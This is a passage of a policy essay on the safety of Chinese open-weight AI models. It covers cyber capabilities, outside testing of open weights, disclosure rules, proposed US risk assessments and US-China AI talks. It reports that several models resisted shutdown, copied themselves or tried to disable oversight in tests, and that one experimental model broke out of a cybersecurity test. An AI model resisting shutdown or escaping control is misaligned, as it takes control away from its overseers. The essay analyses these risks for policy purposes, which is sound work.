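DeepSeek also reports that V4.1 Flash scored higher on cybersecurity tasks than any previous open model, including Kimi K3, but lower than the leading closed models. Under the tiers DeepSeek published later, this result would apparently put V4.1 Flash in L2 for cyberattacks, and the company would have to analyse the risk more closely before releasing the weights.

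Remler wants to judge risk in absolute terms rather than by comparison. In Remler's view, a Chinese model that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American model is better at it. Remler also argues that rankings encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. This is the best reply to the argument from lag, but it is hard to apply because someone has to decide how much ability is too much. Remler's own summary also relies partly on a relative measure, CAISI's 12-fold hijacking ratio.

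Some risks, such as a criminal hijacking a company's AI agent, hardly depend on whether the model is at the frontier. Michael Horowitz, another Council fellow, points out that second-best models spread widely when they are cheap and open, and puts V4's price at no more than a quarter of its American competitors'. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

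### Who checks an open model, and when

DeepSeek's main defence of its approach is that open release lets outsiders inspect how its models behave, an argument it makes in the summary of its risk policy, ChinaTechNews reports. DeepSeek also thinks openness strengthens society's defences, according to 刘.

This is a strong argument about the model itself. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to find that R1-0528 was easy to jailbreak, and anyone who doubts the result can test the same weights today. A reader of OpenAI's system card for o1 has to trust the company much more, because OpenAI chose the tests and can change or withdraw the model. Academics who study attacks can also use an open model without asking. Hanna Foerster, a computer science student at Cambridge, told Hall that some closed providers offer special access for research on defence, but that academics who study attacks find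 it much harder to get.

But few people do this kind of checking, and they usually do it late.

| Test | How the testers used the model | When they reported |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Downloaded weights | After release |
| FAR.AI on V4 Pro | DeepSeek's API | After release |
| UK and US governments on Kimi K3 | Weights not yet public | Four days before the weights |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights | About three weeks after release |
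| Fangcun on V4.1 Flash-1017 | DeepSeek's API | Soon after release |
| Concordia on V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek's API | 104 days after release |

In these six tests, only CAISI used the open weights. FAR.AI, Fangcun and Concordia could have done much the same work on a closed model, and FAR.AI has attacked closed American models through their makers' services. Other research did need the weights, such as China Unicom's experiment in retraining R1 to refuse risky questions more often. But the only test done before the weights could be downloaded, on Kimi K3, was possible only because Moonshot delayed publishing them, so in that case the delay did more for safety than openness did.

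The weights also don't include the training data, the developer's internal test results or the reasons for releasing the model, which a good system card would cover. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model", including an agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. An outsider who tests the weights has to guess how other people will set up that system.

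Open weights may not be available for the most capable models, where outside scrutiny matters most. If DeepSeek built something close to general AI, its own policy might require it to keep the weights private. Stanford HAI also cautions that the Chinese government may stop supporting open-weight development. If the weights were withheld, outsiders would probably have little documentation to rely on either, judging by these developers' past disclosures.

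### Refusing a request and accepting control

Most published safety results for Chinese models concern refusals and jailbreaks. They provide little evidence about whether a far more capable system would stay under human control. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade current harms and existential safety separately, and in 2026 they gave Z.ai and Alibaba a C- for current harms but an F for existential safety.

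A model that anyone can jailbreak might still let its operator switch it off, because refusals concern a model's users, while control depends on what the model does when its operator wants to stop it or change its goals. A model might also refuse every criminal but rewrite a shutdown script to finish its work. DeepSeek's V4 Pro came close to this. The April version refused all of FAR.AI's direct requests, and the August version often interfered with its own shutdown in Concordia's tests.

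Jailbreak results are still some evidence of how well a developer could control general AI. Refusing to help build a bomb is a fairly simple rule, and if a developer can't get its model to keep that rule under pressure, there is little reason to trust the developer with harder ones. DeepSeek's failure to fix R1's jailbreak weakness in V4 Pro is therefore a bad sign. A good jailbreak score would be less informative, because the model might have learned to recognise users' tricks without becoming more willing to accept correction.

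Several published tests bear on control more directly.

| Subject | Published evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | Fangcun and Concordia, on DeepSeek models | What the models do when they don't recognise a test |
| Copying itself | Shanghai AI Laboratory, on models including V3-0324 and R1-0528 | Whether a model would try this in ordinary use |
| Improving itself and acting covertly | Concordia, on V4 Pro 0813 | What DeepSeek's next model can do |
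| Hijacking | CAISI, on DeepSeek models and GLM-5.2 | Whether a model would act against its operator unprompted |

Concordia found V4 Pro's abilities reassuringly limited, but that may not stay true of DeepSeek's models for long. If those abilities grew as fast as the task lengths METR measures, they would be nearly five times as great after eight months. Nobody has shown that they grow that fast, but a developer can't rely on an old test of this kind when it releases a new model.

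DeepSeek seems to understand how broad the problem is. 赵 reports that the company's definition of loss of control includes a model that resists changes to its goals or creates other AI models by itself. DeepSeek's safety results for R1 covered neither behavior.

Even excellent results on all these tests would leave open the main question of how a much more capable system would behave. The results would come from a model that people can still switch off by other means. The more capable system might recognise every test or resist in ways nobody had thought to test, and researchers can't safely build one just to find out.

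The fuller American disclosures don't settle this either. OpenAI's system card for o1 reports Apollo's finding that the model sometimes tried to disable its oversight. Disclosing this is far more useful than silence, because outsiders can study the problem and see whether later models do better, but it doesn't show that the problem has been solved. In 2026, the institute's reviewers gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety, and they gave two American companies, Meta and xAI, the same F as DeepSeek.

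Better disclosure also does not guarantee that a developer can contain its models. OpenAI has much better safety documentation than DeepSeek, but in the summer of 2026 one of its experimental models broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems, according to Hall. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

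### Disclosure rules, a longer lead or wider access

Each of these arguments leads to a different policy. Tegmark blames the poor grades on a lack of regulation. A rule requiring developers to publish test results and safety plans would address the part of his argument that holds up, since outsiders could at least see what exists. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment suggested that more Chinese companies sign the voluntary Seoul Commitments. Z.ai's record since then suggests that signing alone doesn't achieve much.

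People who think the American lead improves safety want to extend it. McGuire would close loopholes in the controls on chips, chipmaking tools and access to American models. Jessica Brandt, also at the Council, would consider sanctions on companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. Either measure could give defenders more time, but neither would make a Chinese model safer once released. Sanctions would also give a developer less reason to cooperate with American testers before releasing a model.

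Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, limiting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. His argument is a good one against restricting only American models, but it is weaker against testing, because a developer can test a model before release and still publish it.

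### Risk assessments within 72 hours

Remler's proposals for the Center for a New American Security are based on judging risk in absolute terms. The main one is for the US Commerce Department to publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. CAISI took 36 days to publish its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, so it would have to publish 12 times as fast to meet that deadline.

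A CAISI assessment within 72 hours of release would help a business choosing a model in its first week. But it would come too late to prevent the release, and anyone who had already downloaded the weights would keep them. Three days is also too short to invent new attacks or to check carefully whether a model recognised a shutdown test as a test. A sensible version would be a short report within 72 hours that clearly lists what CAISI has not yet tested, followed by a full report.

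Remler also recommends that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issue alerts about Chinese models and set up a centre where companies share information about AI threats. The Commerce Department would write testing guidelines for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers, and publish a report on Chinese AI twice a year. The State Department would meet allies every month to compare findings. The Energy Department would run a classified programme of attacks on Chinese models.

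The guidelines for cloud companies might help ordinary users most, since a company that hosts an open-weight model can add the guardrail that the downloaded model lacks. Classified tests could cover weapons questions that nobody should publish, but the public would learn little from them.

The plan is also aimed only at China. Remler thinks Western researchers have concentrated on American models and given Chinese developers "a free pass". That was a fair complaint about testing for loss of control until Chinese groups began to publish their own results. But American open-weight models can't be recalled either. CAISI found that OpenAI's gpt-oss solved more hacking tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1, and a rule only for Chinese systems would not cover gpt-oss.

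### Talks between Washington and Beijing

If controlling advanced AI is an unsolved problem everywhere, the US and Chinese governments have reason to work on it together. At a summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

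The American name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because they are not specifically about systems beyond human ability. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government's statement refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

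An incident channel could help if a model escaped its developer's control and began attacking systems in the other country. It would help less with a downloaded model, because neither government could recall the copies. A quick warning might still give defenders time to prepare.

Sharing test methods would do more to fill the gaps in the record. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries planned to share them in the next round of the dialogue, in Shenzhen in November. If CAISI and a Chinese evaluator ran the same shutdown tests on DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models, people could compare the rates directly without having to trust one government's testers.

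Observers disagree about whether Beijing would want this. Remler considers China's AI rules a tool of political control, not safety rules in the Western sense. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is more hopeful. According to Chang and Hsiao, he told the Financial Times that many Chinese regulators trained as engineers and understand the danger of losing control. Both views could be right, since a government that wants to control its citizens may want to control AI as well.

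After the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent highlighted an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American companies must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. People who find the Chinese models' lag reassuring draw the opposite lesson from it. Bessent did not mention any agreement on testing. Trump had rejected global regulation of AI at the same summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).
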